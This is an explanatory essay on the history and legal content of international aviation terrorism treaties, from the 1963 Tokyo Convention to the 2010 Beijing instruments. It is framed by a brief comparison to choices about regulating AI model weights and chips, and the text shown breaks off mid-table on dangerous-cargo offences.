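# Aviation terrorism treaties and controls on explosives after bombings, and what they suggest for AI

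## What are these treaties and controls, and what existed before them?

Aviation security law consists of the treaties, technical standards and national rules that states use to try to prevent attacks on civil aircraft and punish the attackers. Governments built most of it between the 1960s and 2010 in response to hijacking and sabotage. Hijacking, which the treaties call unlawful seizure, means taking control of an aircraft in flight by force or threat. Sabotage means destroying or endangering an aircraft without taking control of it, for example with a bomb. A hijacker is on board and has to land somewhere, so some government will usually have a chance to arrest them. Investigators may spend years working out who committed an act of sabotage, because the saboteur may never have boarded the aircraft.

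Most of the treaties deal with punishment. They require each state party (a state that has ratified or joined the treaty) to treat certain acts as crimes. Since the Hague Convention of 1970, they have also included a duty known as "extradite or prosecute", under which a state that finds a suspect on its soil must either hand the person over to another state or submit the case to its own prosecutors.

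Technical controls, by contrast, bind the people who make, sell or screen things, nearly all of whom have no criminal purpose. The clearest example in this field is a 1991 convention on plastic explosives, which are mouldable and give off so little vapour that dogs and instruments have trouble finding them. According to ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the Convention*, manufacturers must during production add a detection agent, a substance that evaporates readily and so makes the explosive easier to detect before anyone uses it. An identification taggant is instead a coded additive meant to survive the explosion and help investigators trace the material's source. Governments now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence. They can punish people who misuse an AI system, or they can control its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model)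 and the specialised chips that run it.

### Too many courts, or none

Before states could agree on punishing hijackers, they had to settle whose courts could try them. A criminal court normally needs some link between the crime and its own state. Lloyd Jones (1982) lists the usual links in *Three International Conventions on Hijacking and Offences on Board Aircraft*, a guide for Commonwealth governments considering joining the treaties. The crime may have happened on the state's territory, the offender or victim may be one of its nationals, or the act may threaten its vital interests. Any state can try a few crimes, above all piracy, without such a link. Many states also treat ships and aircraft on their registers much like their own territory.

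A single flight can have several of these links. Klimek (1971), in *International Law-Convention on Offenses and Certain Other Acts Committed on Board Aircraft*, imagined a jet of the British airline BOAC flying from Paris to Chicago. An Italian passenger tries to hijack it and murders a German stewardess over Indiana, and the aircraft makes a forced landing in Canada. Britain can claim jurisdiction because the aircraft is British, Italy because the killer is Italian, Germany because the victim is German, the United States because the murder happened in its airspace, and Canada because the aircraft landed there. If hijacking counts as piracy, every other country can claim jurisdiction too.

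Real cases had shown the opposite problem. In *United States v. Cordova* (1950), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York heard the case of a man accused of assaulting the pilot of an American aircraft over the high seas, between Puerto Rico and New York, in August 1948. Federal law at the time covered crimes on vessels on the high seas. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Aircraft Jurisdiction*, the court held that an aircraft was not a vessel and that "over" the high seas did not mean "on" them. No other federal statute applied, so the judge could not enter judgment against Cordova. Congress then extended the law to American aircraft over the high seas.

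An English court found a different gap six years later in *R v Martin* (1956), which Lloyd Jones describes. Prosecutors charged the defendants with possessing raw opium on a British aircraft between Bahrain and Singapore. A statute allowed English courts to try offences committed on British aircraft abroad, but the judge ruled that the drug regulations applied only to acts committed in England, so there was no offence to try. A state therefore needed both courts that could try offences on its aircraft and criminal laws that applied to the people on board.

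Piracy law fitted hijacking badly, though it might have avoided these problems because any state may try a pirate. Under the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas, piracy must be committed for private ends, and Lloyd Jones points out that most hijackers had openly political ones. Piracy must also take place outside the jurisdiction of any state, whereas hijackers often seized aircraft in a country's airspace. Finally, the definition seems to require an attack by one ship or aircraft on another, which would rule out almost every recorded hijacking, since the hijacker is normally a passenger on the seized aircraft.

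A government could also have the legal power it needed and choose not to use it. From July 1947, people fleeing Romania, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria hijacked aircraft to the West. *Plane Hijackings between Cuba and the United States* (Porat, 2024) shows that Western governments readily gave them asylum. American officials told Czechoslovakia that no law required them to send a hijacker back, and they took the same position with Cuba after Fidel Castro came to power in 1959. In one case, nine hijackers received asylum even though a guard on the aircraft had been murdered.

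In 1961 hijackers began to take aircraft in the other direction, from the United States to Cuba. That August the Cuban government proposed that each country return both the aircraft and the hijackers. The Kennedy administration agreed to return aircraft but not people. Porat thinks this was probably because it did not want to commit itself to sending back Cubans it regarded as refugees. Porat relies mainly on American documents, so the account is a better guide to Washington's reasoning than to Havana's. Still, the episode shows that punishing hijackers was difficult partly for political reasons from the start, and that the United States, later a leading advocate of extradition, was then one of the governments blocking it.

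### From draft to binding treaty

Dealing with the gaps in jurisdiction became the job of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency in Montreal that sets rules for civil aviation. ICAO is based on a 1944 treaty, the Chicago Convention, which came into force in April 1947 according to LegaCarta's *Convention on International Civil Aviation*. ICAO writes technical standards, including the aviation security standards in Annex 17 of its rulebook, and brings governments together to negotiate treaties. It has no police or courts, and governments have to carry out the treaties themselves.

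The first of the security treaties took about seven years to get from preliminary studies to signature. ICAO's Legal Committee began studying crime on board aircraft in 1956 and drew up a draft in 1959. Representatives of 61 governments met in Tokyo in 1963, and on 14 September states began to sign the Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts Committed on Board Aircraft, usually called the Tokyo Convention.

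A government that signs a treaty signals that it accepts the text and intends to seek whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, but it is not yet bound. It then ratifies the treaty by depositing a formal document with the treaty's custodian, in this case ICAO. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, with the same effect. The treaty enters into force only after a number of ratifications that the negotiators choose in advance, and it then binds only the states that have joined. For the Tokyo Convention, Article 21 of the United Nations' *Convention on offences and certain other acts committed on board aircraft* (1969) set the threshold at twelve ratifications plus ninety days.

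Portugal ratified first, in November 1964, but only six of the required twelve states had ratified by the end of 1967. The other six followed between October 1968 and September 1969, in the middle of the worst run of hijackings up to then. The United States was last, and the convention entered into force on 4 December 1969, more than six years after the conference. The timing suggests that the hijackings, more than the merits of the text, prompted governments to ratify, although the dates alone cannot establish that.

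A treaty can oblige a state that ratifies it to extend its criminal law to its aircraft, but in many countries only the legislature can change that law. Britain passed its Tokyo Convention Act in 1967, the year before it ratified the convention, and used it to close the gap that *R v Martin* had exposed.

### What the Tokyo Convention required

The convention's main achievement was to ensure that at least one state could always try a crime on board. Article 3 allows the state where an aircraft is registered to exercise jurisdiction over offences on board, wherever the aircraft is flying, and requires that state to establish the necessary jurisdiction in its own law. Other states keep their existing claims to jurisdiction. The convention does not rank these claims or protect a defendant from a second trial in another state, so Klimek's imaginary hijacker could still be tried in several states.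 Lloyd Jones thought this a minor defect compared with the benefit of having a competent court in every case.

A second group of articles gives powers to the aircraft's commander. A commander who has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is endangering the flight or disrupting good order may restrain that person and put them off at the next landing. If the aircraft lands in a state party, the commander may hand over anyone suspected of a serious offence to the authorities there. Crew and passengers who act within these rules are protected from lawsuits by the person they restrained.

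Only Article 11 deals with hijacking. States parties must take all appropriate measures to restore control of the aircraft to its lawful commander. The state where it lands must let the passengers and crew continue their journey as soon as practicable, and must return the aircraft and its cargo to those entitled to them. This is close to the bargain the United States and Cuba had made two years earlier. The article does not specify what should happen to the hijacker.

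The convention requires little on that last matter. The landing state has to make a preliminary enquiry into the facts. It must detain the suspect only if it is satisfied that the circumstances warrant it, and only for as long as it takes to begin criminal or extradition proceedings. It then reports its findings to the state of registration and the suspect's own country, and indicates whether it intends to exercise jurisdiction, which it is free to decline. Under Article 16, nothing in the convention creates a duty to extradite. If the landing state's law does not require the hijacker's presence for a trial or an extradition case, Article 15 even allows the hijacker to travel on to a destination of his or her choice, subject to the rules on entry and expulsion.

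The convention also left the crime undefined. It did not require states to make hijacking an offence, and few had done so. The United States had added "aircraft piracy" to its law, after the Senate Committee on Commerce backed a bill to make it a federal crime to take control of an aircraft by force. Italy had no such offence when a hijacker flew from California to Rome in 1969. Klimek reports that an Italian court tried him for kidnapping, assault and illegal possession of weapons. States could therefore punish hijackers under ordinary criminal law, but had no treaty duty to do so.

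The convention was only partly a response to hijacking, although Klimek presents it as the world's answer to the problem. The drafting history fits Lloyd Jones's reading better. The Legal Committee started work in 1956, before the first hijackings out of Cuba, and Article 11 was added through American and Venezuelan proposals at a session in Rome in 1962. Richard Wilberforce, one of the British signatories, wrote in 1963 about the temptations that air travel offered to criminals, and his examples were smugglers' goods: gold, drugs, diamonds and secret plans. The negotiators were mainly closing the *Cordova* and *Martin* gaps. Klimek notes that the United States and others strongly opposed requiring the state of registration to use the jurisdiction that the convention gave it.

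The convention barely covers sabotage. It applies to acts by a person on board, so, as Klimek observes, it excludes someone who plants a bomb and stays on the ground.

Lloyd Jones counts 67 hijackings from 1930 to 1967, then 35 in 1968 and 87 in 1969. Klimek's figures are lower because they cover only successful hijackings, but they rise just as steeply, from 5 in 1967 to 30 in 1968 and 46 by early September 1969. The Tokyo Convention did not take effect until December 1969, so it neither caused nor slowed the rise. By then, governments could see that a duty to return hijacked aircraft would not deter hijackers who expected to be safe after landing, and ICAO had already started work on a stronger treaty.

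The Tokyo Convention remains in force and has become nearly universal. ICAO's current list of parties, *Convention relative aux infractions et à certains autres actes survenant à bord*, has 188 entries. Some states joined late, including the Soviet Union in 1988, Cuba in 2001 and Somalia in 2025. States now use the convention mainly against disruptive passengers. A 2014 protocol on such passengers amended it and took effect in 2020.

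### The attacks and the treaties that followed

Some of the later treaties became binding much faster than others. The Hague Convention, which needed ten ratifications, took ten months, while the convention on plastic explosives took more than seven years. The left-hand column of the table lists the events that came before each treaty and that it most plainly addresses. An attack that came before a treaty did not necessarily cause it, as the origins of the Tokyo Convention show.

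| Attack or wave | Instrument that followed | Signed | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes in flight that no court could try; hijackings out of Eastern Europe from 1947 and between Cuba and the United States from 1958 | Tokyo Convention, on offences on board aircraft | 14 September 1963 | 4 December 1969 |
| Hijacking wave of 1968–1970 | Hague Convention, on hijacking | 16 December 1970 | 14 October 1971 |
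| Bombs on Swissair and Austrian Airlines aircraft, 21 February 1970 | Montreal Convention, on sabotage | 23 September 1971 | 26 January 1973 |
| Attacks at Rome and Vienna airports, 27 December 1985 | Airports Protocol to the Montreal Convention | 24 February 1988 | 6 August 1989 |
| Bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, 21 December 1988, and of UTA Flight 772 over Niger, 19 September 1989 | Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives | 1 March 1991 | 21 June 1998 |
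| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Beijing Convention, on aircraft as weapons and other new threats | 10 September 2010 | 1 July 2018 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Beijing Protocol, which updates the Hague Convention | 10 September 2010 | 1 January 2018 |

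## How did hijackings produce the Hague Convention of 1970?

Sources disagree on the size of the hijacking wave that began in 1968. Porat counts 85 aircraft hijacked worldwide in 1969, 40 of them belonging to American airlines. The Commonwealth's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, a chapter of the Lloyd Jones guide, gives 87 for 1969 and 35 for 1968. Poulantzas (1971), in *The Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, counted 30 for 1968, including failed attempts. Klimek also counted 30, but included only successful hijackings, so at least one of the two lists is probably incomplete. Private aircraft also complicate the count. Volpe and Stewart (1970), in *Aircraft Hijacking*, list 18 successful hijackings of American aircraft in 1968, five of them involving private aircraft. Volpe was the U.S. Secretary of Transportation, and Stewart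 was a government lawyer who took part in the treaty negotiations.

Porat reports 326 hijacking attempts worldwide from 1968 to 1972, or one every 5.6 days. Volpe and Stewart quote ICAO's count of 118 aircraft seizures and 14 cases of sabotage or armed attack between January 1969 and June 1970. These incidents affected the airlines of 47 countries and killed 96 people.

### Transport, hostages and ransom

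Most hijackers in 1968 wanted transport. Of the 30 hijackings and attempts on Poulantzas's list, 24 were by people trying to reach Cuba. The passengers usually came home quickly, and Cuba released most aircraft within six to eight hours. *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Under Secretaries Committee*, which Irwin wrote for President Nixon in late 1970, put the number of aircraft hijacked to Cuba since 1962 at more than a hundred. No one had died and no aircraft had been lost on those flights, although some failed attempts had ended in death or serious injury.

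A more dangerous kind of hijacking began in July 1968, when three members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a Marxist–Leninist militant group, seized El Al Flight 426 between Rome and Tel Aviv and took it to Algiers. According to Porat, the group held twelve Israeli men for a month, until Israel agreed to exchange them for Arab prisoners. Porat considers this the first hijacking meant to win publicity and the release of prisoners. Other groups copied it. In the summer of 1970, six hijackers threatened to blow up an Olympic Airways aircraft at Athens unless Greece freed seven Arab prisoners, and Greece released them about a month later.

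Hijacking for money became common only after governments had signed the Hague Convention, and Porat dates it from 1971. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Response to Hijackings*, a set of summaries of diplomatic papers, includes the case of two Americans who took a Western Airlines aircraft to Algeria with $500,000 in ransom. In November 1972, three fugitives on a Southern Airways flight demanded $10 million and threatened to crash the plane into a nuclear facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

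Governments' responses depended partly on the hijacker's motive. Many governments were willing to shelter a person escaping a dictatorship, and some sympathised with the Palestinian cause. Extortionists had no such support, but extortion was not yet the main problem while states were negotiating the convention.

### The dispute over asylum

ICAO began work on a new treaty before hijackings peaked. In September 1968 its Assembly, meeting in Buenos Aires, resolved that Article 11 of the Tokyo Convention was not a complete remedy for hijacking. It urged states to join that convention and asked ICAO's Council to study other measures as soon as possible. The Council referred the work to the Legal Committee, whose chairman appointed a subcommittee of thirteen states. They included the United States and Colombia, the two countries that hijackers hit most often in 1969, as well as both Israel and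 Algeria.

The subcommittee first met in February 1969. The United States proposed requiring every state to return a hijacker to the country where the aircraft was registered, unless the hijacker was a national of the state holding him. No other member supported this. Only Colombia supported an American proposal that hijacking should not count as a political offence in extradition cases. Only Colombia and Nigeria supported a third proposal, for the treaty itself to provide a legal basis for extradition. According to a State Department letter that Volpe and Stewart reproduce, the majority wanted hijacking to be punishable but preferred to leave extradition and prosecution to each state's normal practice.

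The United States was also asking governments to deny hijackers political asylum, though it had itself sheltered hijackers from Eastern Europe and Cuba. Porat describes an American plan for a protocol to the Tokyo Convention that would have barred asylum for any hijacker and required states to try hijackers or extradite them. In return, hijackers would have been immune from charges other than hijacking.

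The governments that found an absolute ban on asylum unacceptable had little in common. Some were defending a principle and others their allies. Denmark and Britain had long traditions of respect for human rights, and South American states were used to taking in one another's dissidents. Algeria was a refuge for hijackers from several militant groups. Irwin's paper adds France, which was protecting its ties with developing countries, and describes Belgium and the Scandinavian states as unenthusiastic.

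Existing extradition law was little help to governments that did want to send hijackers back. Green (1971), in *Piracy of Aircraft and the Law*, explains that states have no general duty to extradite. They must do so only under a treaty with the other country, and the treaty normally has to list the crime. Hijacking was too new to appear on most lists. Many countries also refuse to extradite people for political offences. In early 1971, Canada used deportation instead of extradition to return a 19-year-old American who had diverted an aircraft there on his way to be inducted into the army. Immigration officials deported him as an illegal entrant and handed him to American officers at the border. That January, Pakistan instead gave asylum to two Kashmiris who had hijacked an Indian airliner to Lahore.

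### A draft before Dawson's Field

The subcommittee met again in September and October 1969 and produced a draft. The draft required states to punish or extradite hijackers, but left each state its usual discretion over whether to do either. The full Legal Committee approved much the same text in March 1970 and recommended a diplomatic conference. By early July, ICAO had scheduled that conference for December in The Hague.

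The worst attack of the period came two months later, on 6 September 1970, when PFLP teams seized three airliners and failed to take a fourth, an El Al flight from Amsterdam to New York. They flew the TWA and Swissair aircraft to Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip near Zarqa in Jordan, where a hijacked British airliner soon joined them. The hijackers flew the other airliner seized on 6 September, a Pan American Boeing 747, via Beirut to Cairo, where they blew it up after the passengers had left.

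At first the hijackers held 305 passengers and crew from the TWA and Swissair flights. Poulantzas writes that they demanded the release of seven guerrillas held in Britain, Switzerland and West Germany. According to U.S. State Department summaries, they then emptied the three aircraft in the desert and destroyed them, but kept more than 50 hostages, most of them American. Jordan's army could not intervene without endangering the hostages. The seven guerrillas eventually went free.

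On 11 September Nixon said it was imperative that all countries accept the convention due to come before the Hague conference. He also called for suspending air services to states that sheltered such hijackers, but ICAO's Council agreed only that governments should consult one another about it.

Delegates from 77 states met in The Hague from 1 to 16 December. The American and Soviet delegations both wanted the text to treat hijacking as a serious crime whatever the motive, and the Eastern bloc argued for compulsory extradition. Neither superpower got everything it wanted. Thirteen Western European delegations and Australia made a joint proposal on what became Article 7, the duty to extradite or prosecute. Tanzania and Algeria voted against the article, and thirteen delegations abstained, including Colombia, the only consistent supporter of the United States in 1969. The convention then passed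 by 74 votes to none. Algeria abstained mainly because the text took no account of the hijacker's motives, and Chile abstained because its new government had not had time to send instructions.

The Dawson's Field hijackings may explain why the treaty was tougher than the draft, but not why there was a treaty, since the draft and the conference date already existed. Porat finds that the American position gained support after September, and Volpe and Stewart report that the American government thought the final text stronger than the Legal Committee's draft. John Rhinelander, who signed for the United States, pointed to one major addition made at the conference, a requirement that every party be able to try a hijacker found on its soil, wherever the crime took place. These judgements are mostly American, and hijackings continued elsewhere that autumn, so one cannot attribute the change to a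 single attack.

About fifty states signed the convention on 16 December 1970 (Volpe and Stewart give both 49 and 50). It had the required ten ratifications by 14 September 1971 and entered into force thirty days later, on 14 October (United Nations, *Convention for the Suppression of unlawful seizure of aircraft*). The United States, the Soviet Union, Israel and Jordan were among the first fifteen parties. Asylum remained a sensitive subject even in Washington. Eliot, in *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, expected the Senate to approve the treaty without serious opposition but warned that senators might ask how it would affect political refugees.

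### What counts as hijacking

Article 1 supplies the definition that the Tokyo Convention lacked. Anyone on board an aircraft in flight commits the offence by unlawfully seizing or taking control of it through force, the threat of force or any other form of intimidation. Anyone on board who attempts this or helps someone else do it also commits the offence. Motive is irrelevant, so the refugee, the guerrilla and the extortionist all commit the same crime. An aircraft is in flight from the time its external doors close after boarding until one is opened to let people off. After a forced landing, the flight continues until the authorities take charge.

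The definition is narrower than it may look. The Commonwealth guide lists several cases that fall outside it:

- a crew that diverts its own aircraft, whether for a bribe or for reasons of its own;
- a person who gains control purely by deceit;
- a person on the ground who threatens by radio to set off a bomb on board;
- an accomplice who smuggles a gun aboard and leaves before departure.

Some delegates at The Hague tried to extend the convention to accomplices on the ground, but failed. The guide calls this omission regrettable but says it does little harm, because local criminal law will usually cover a person who never left the country.

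The convention also excludes military, customs and police aircraft. It generally applies only if the aircraft takes off or actually lands outside its state of registration, which leaves a purely domestic hijacking to domestic law. But the articles on custody, prosecution and extradition still apply if the hijacker is later found in another country.

Under Article 2, each party must make the offence punishable by "severe penalties". The text sets no minimum.

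### One hijacking, four states

An invented case shows how the remaining articles work together. A Brazilian airline leases an aircraft without crew from a Canadian company, and the aircraft stays registered in Canada. On a flight from Brazil to Portugal, a Brazilian passenger draws a gun and forces the pilot to land in Morocco. The hijacker escapes from the airport, and police find him in Sweden three months later. Canada, Brazil, Morocco and Sweden are all parties to the convention.

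Under the Hague Convention, Morocco has much the same duties towards the aircraft and the people on board as under the Tokyo Convention. If the hijacker had stayed, Morocco would also have had to extradite him or send the case to its prosecutors.

Article 4 then settles who can try him. Canada must have jurisdiction because the aircraft is on its register, Morocco because the aircraft landed there with him on board, and Brazil because the airline leasing the aircraft has its main place of business there. Sweden has no connection with the crime, but it must be able to try him if it does not extradite him to one of the other three. Rhinelander emphasised this addition, which comes close to the universal jurisdiction that states have over pirates. Jacobson (1972), in *From Piracy on the High Seas to Piracy in the High Skies*, calls the result "a special kind of statutory piracy". Britain put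 this into practice with its Hijacking Act of 1971, which made hijacking a crime in English law whatever the hijacker's nationality and wherever the aircraft was.

If Sweden is satisfied that the circumstances warrant it, it must detain the man or otherwise make sure he stays available. It must investigate the facts, help him contact a Brazilian consul, and notify Canada and Brazil. It may also notify Morocco if it thinks that advisable.

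Canada, Brazil and Morocco may all now ask for him. The convention does not rank their requests, because an American proposal to put the state of registration first had failed. Article 8 instead removes some of the obstacles that Green described:

- If Sweden already has an extradition treaty with the state making the request, the convention adds hijacking to its list of crimes.
- If there is no such treaty and Swedish law requires one, Sweden may use the convention in its place, but does not have to.
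- If Swedish law does not require a treaty, Sweden must recognise hijacking as an extraditable offence.
- If a treaty covers only crimes committed on the requesting state's territory, Sweden must treat the hijacking as if it had also happened in Canada, Brazil and Morocco.

Sweden can still refuse all three, because its own conditions for extradition continue to apply and may protect political offenders. If it refuses, Article 7 obliges it, "without exception whatsoever", to submit the case to its prosecutors, who must decide as they would for any ordinary serious offence. The suspect goes on trial in Sweden, thousands of kilometres from the crime, if they think the evidence is good enough, but they can drop the case if they think it is too weak. Sweden meets its obligation to submit the case either way, and must report the outcome to ICAO. It would have the same duty even if none of Canada,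 Brazil and Morocco had joined the convention.

### A duty to submit the case

Porat calls the wording of Article 7 a hedge, because a state has to submit the case to its prosecutors but does not have to prosecute. A government that sympathised with a hijacker could submit the case and accept a decision not to charge him. The convention also did not change the political-offence exception to extradition. A Turkish case showed how unpredictable that exception could be. Turkish judges first ruled that a Lithuanian and his son, who had hijacked a Soviet aircraft in October 1970, were political offenders entitled to asylum. In March 1971 the appeal court in Ankara held that the hijacking was an ordinary crime and left the decision on extradition to the government.

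A trial did not guarantee a severe punishment either. Lebanon gave a three-year sentence to a Frenchman who had hijacked a TWA aircraft to Beirut, then cut it to the nine months he had already served. Poulantzas collected other sentences from before the convention took effect. An Austrian court gave a man one year for hijacking a Czechoslovak aircraft. American courts imposed terms from 15 years to life, and a Leningrad court sentenced two people to death for a plot to seize a small aircraft, although the Soviet Supreme Court commuted both sentences to 15 years. Since the convention does not define "severe", each of these governments could claim to meet the standard.

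Irwin found no sign that Jordan had tried to arrest the Dawson's Field hijackers by late 1970. Egypt had detained the men who destroyed the 747 but had taken no steps to prosecute them. Neither country was yet bound by the convention, so neither was violating it, but these cases show the problem it had to solve.

Defenders of the compromise thought a stricter treaty would have attracted few members. The Commonwealth guide argues that compulsory extradition could not have won general support for a crime so often political, and that it would be unreasonable to make states give up all discretion over prosecutions. From the treaty's comparison of hijacking with ordinary serious offences, the guide also predicts prosecution "in the vast majority of cases", but it offers no record of actual cases. The argument about membership has better evidence, since a hundred states had joined by the time of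 the guide. Rhinelander took a similar view in 1970, saying that the convention deprived hijackers of "asylum from prosecution". The words "from prosecution" matter because a state could still let a hijacker stay, provided that it first put the case to its prosecutors.

Negotiators later reused the "extradite or prosecute" formula well beyond aviation. In a survey, the United Nations identified more than 60 multilateral agreements relevant to this duty. According to a later United Nations text, the duty appears in every convention concluded since 1970 against a particular form of international terrorism.

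## How were the treaties extended to bombs, airports and aircraft used as weapons?

The Hague Convention left out attackers who stayed on the ground, such as someone who put a bomb in the hold or fired at an airliner. Governments covered sabotage in a separate convention in 1971, added attacks on airports in 1988, and added the use of aircraft as weapons in 2010. Each time they defined new crimes and applied the same duty to extradite or prosecute.

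### Sabotage and the Montreal Convention

Lloyd Jones cites an ICAO estimate that explosions on board destroyed 22 aircraft and killed more than 400 people between 1949 and 1970. Two explosions on 21 February 1970 prompted governments to act. A bomb brought down Swissair Flight 330 shortly after it left Zurich, killing all 47 people on board. Another exploded on an Austrian Airlines aircraft, which landed safely.

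ICAO's Assembly held an extraordinary session in Montreal that June and told the Legal Committee to draft a convention. The committee drafted one in London in September and October, before the Hague conference met. Delegates negotiated the final text in Montreal a year later, and 31 states signed the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Civil Aviation on 23 September 1971. It entered into force on 26 January 1973, thirty days after the tenth ratification. By May 2024 it had 189 parties, three more than the Hague Convention, according to ICAO's *Promotion of the Ratification of International Air Law Instruments* (2024).

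Article 1 lists five offences. A person commits one by unlawfully and intentionally:

- using violence against someone on an aircraft in flight, if this is likely to endanger the aircraft;
- destroying an aircraft in service, or damaging it so that it cannot fly or is likely to be unsafe in flight;
- placing on an aircraft in service, or causing someone else to place there, a device or substance likely to have one of those effects;
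- destroying, damaging or interfering with air navigation facilities, if this is likely to endanger aircraft in flight;
- passing on information that he or she knows to be false, and so endangering an aircraft in flight.

Attempting any of these is also an offence, and so is being an accomplice, even one who never boards the aircraft. Lloyd Jones reads the word "intentionally" as applying to the act, not its results. On this reading, someone who deliberately places a dangerous device on an aircraft commits the offence even if it never explodes and even if they didn't mean it to destroy the aircraft.

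"In flight" means the same as in the Hague Convention and starts only when the doors close, by which time a saboteur may have finished. The second and third offences therefore use "in service", which begins when ground staff or crew start preparing the aircraft for a particular flight and ends 24 hours after it lands. If an aircraft lands at noon on Monday and stays parked, a person who damages it that night commits an offence even though no one is on board. The same damage on Wednesday morning falls outside the convention unless preparations for the next flight have begun. Lloyd Jones thought the period too short, but read the convention as probably covering a bomb placed between periods of service if it is still on the aircraft when the next one begins.

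The drafters copied most of the Montreal Convention's remaining articles from the Hague Convention, including those on penalties, extradition and submitting a case to prosecutors. Libya later relied on the Montreal Convention at the International Court of Justice when the United States and Britain demanded that it hand over the Lockerbie suspects.

The main changes account for offenders who may be on the ground. Every party must be able to try offences committed on its own territory, which the Hague Convention had not required. The state of registration must also be able to try attacks on its aircraft from outside, and Lloyd Jones gives the example of a missile fired from the ground while the aircraft is over another country. The conference rejected a proposal to give the same duty to any state that felt the effects of an attack. A state must also be able to try a suspect who is merely present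 in its territory, but only for the first three offences on the list, not for interference with navigation facilities or false information.

Unlike its predecessor, the convention requires parties to try to take all practicable measures to prevent the offences. A state with reason to expect an attack must also share what it knows with the states that would have jurisdiction. Neither duty specifies how airports should search bags or guard aircraft. Although a bombing had prompted the treaty, governments left how to keep bombs off aircraft to national rules and ICAO's technical standards.

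### Airports after Rome and Vienna

On 27 December 1985, gunmen attacked travellers at Rome and Vienna airports, killing more than a dozen people. The Montreal Convention did not cover shootings in a terminal, because the victims were not on an aircraft in flight and the gunmen had not sabotaged one. Italy and Austria could prosecute the attackers for murder under their own laws. But if an accomplice fled to a third country, neither aviation treaty obliged that country to extradite or prosecute.

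A protocol signed in Montreal on 24 February 1988 created that obligation by adding new offences to the 1971 convention. ICAO's *Draft Report on the Work of the Legal Committee* (2009) sets out the amended convention. It is an offence to use a device, substance or weapon for an act of violence against a person at an international airport, if the act causes or is likely to cause serious injury or death. It is also an offence to use one to destroy or seriously damage the airport's facilities, or to disrupt its services. Either way, the act must endanger safety at the airport or be likely to, which excludes ordinary fights and strikes.

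The protocol also covers out-of-service aircraft parked at the airport, which closes part of the gap Lloyd Jones had complained about. It entered into force on 6 August 1989 and had 177 parties by May 2024.

### What September 11 added

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 seized four aircraft, which was already the central crime in the Hague Convention. ICAO's Assembly still ordered a review of the treaties less than a month later. *September 11 Inspired Aviation Counter-Terrorism Convention and Protocol Adopted* (van der Toorn, 2011) reports that the review found no specific offence of using an aircraft to kill people and destroy property. It also found that the treaties did not deal properly with weapons of mass destruction, or with people who organise an attack or conspire in it. The gap on organisers was especially important after September 11, because the hijackers were dead and only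 the people who had planned or supported the attacks could still stand trial.

A conference in Beijing adopted two treaties on 10 September 2010. The Beijing Convention replaces the Montreal Convention and the airports protocol for the states that join it, and the Beijing Protocol amends the Hague Convention. Besides the existing sabotage and airport offences, the Beijing Convention covers:

- using an aircraft in service for the purpose of causing death, serious injury, or serious damage to property or the environment;
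- releasing from an aircraft a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or an explosive, radioactive or similar substance, in a way that causes or is likely to cause such harm;
- using the same weapons or substances in that way against an aircraft or on board one;
- transporting certain weapons and dangerous materials by air.

Using an aircraft as a weapon is an offence only if it is done for the purpose of causing harm, so a reckless pilot who crashes into a building has not committed this offence. The Legal Committee's 2009 draft shows that its members also considered a wider test, which would have covered using an aircraft in a manner likely to cause harm.

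Under the Beijing Protocol, a hijacker no longer has to be on board. ICAO's *Final Act of the International Conference on Air Law* (2010), which contains the amended Hague text, defines the crime as seizing or controlling an aircraft in service by force, threat, coercion, intimidation or "any technological means". This covers someone on the ground who takes control of an aircraft by threatening over the radio to blow it up, which the 1970 definition did not. ICAO's *Current Information for States on Ratification Matters* (2026) reports that the ICAO Assembly has also urged members to ratify the two Beijing treaties as a defence against cyberattacks.

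Both treaties also cover people who act before or after an attack. It is an offence to credibly threaten to commit one of the main crimes, to organise or direct others to commit one, or to knowingly help an offender escape justice. Each state must also criminalise agreeing with others to commit an attack, or contributing to one by a group with a common purpose, or both, even if nobody attempts the attack. States have this choice because common-law countries usually prosecute conspiracy, while many civil-law countries prosecute membership of a criminal association. Van der Toorn writes that no earlier UN counter-terrorism convention contained such a provision, and that it is meant to let police make arrests before an attack.

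The amended Hague text also allows, but does not require, states to hold a company liable when a person in charge of managing or controlling it commits an offence in that role. The liability can be criminal, civil or administrative, and individuals remain liable as well. A state that adopts such a rule must try to make the sanctions effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

The Beijing treaties' ban on the political-offence exception may affect extradition more than any of their other changes. The Hague and Montreal Conventions did not restrict the exception. A party to the Beijing treaties cannot refuse extradition solely because the crime was political, but it can still refuse if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request is meant to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin, political opinion or gender. Parties must also be able to try their own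 nationals for these offences wherever they commit them.

Van der Toorn, a member of the Australian delegation, thought that widely accepted treaties could help prevent another September 11. This is plausible only if the treaties help police catch the planners, since the threat of prison is unlikely to deter hijackers who intend to die. The Legal Committee's draft also kept the old rule that excluded most purely domestic attacks, and the September 11 flights were domestic flights on American aircraft. If the same attack happened again, the convention would apply mainly to suspects found outside the United States.

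### The dispute over dangerous cargo

Australia proposed the transport offence, with support from several other states. Its model was a 2005 protocol on crimes at sea, and its aim was to stop people from moving materials for weapons of mass destruction by air. The Legal Committee's draft divided the cargo into four groups, each with its own mental test:

| Cargo | What the person must know or intend |
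|---|---|
| Explosive or radioactive material | Knows that someone means to use it, or threaten to use it, to cause death, injury or damage in order to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government |
| A biological, chemical or nuclear weapon | Knows what it is |
| Nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it | Knows that it is for a nuclear explosive or for nuclear activity outside international safeguards |
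| Equipment, materials, software or technology that contributes significantly to making or delivering such a weapon | Intends that use |

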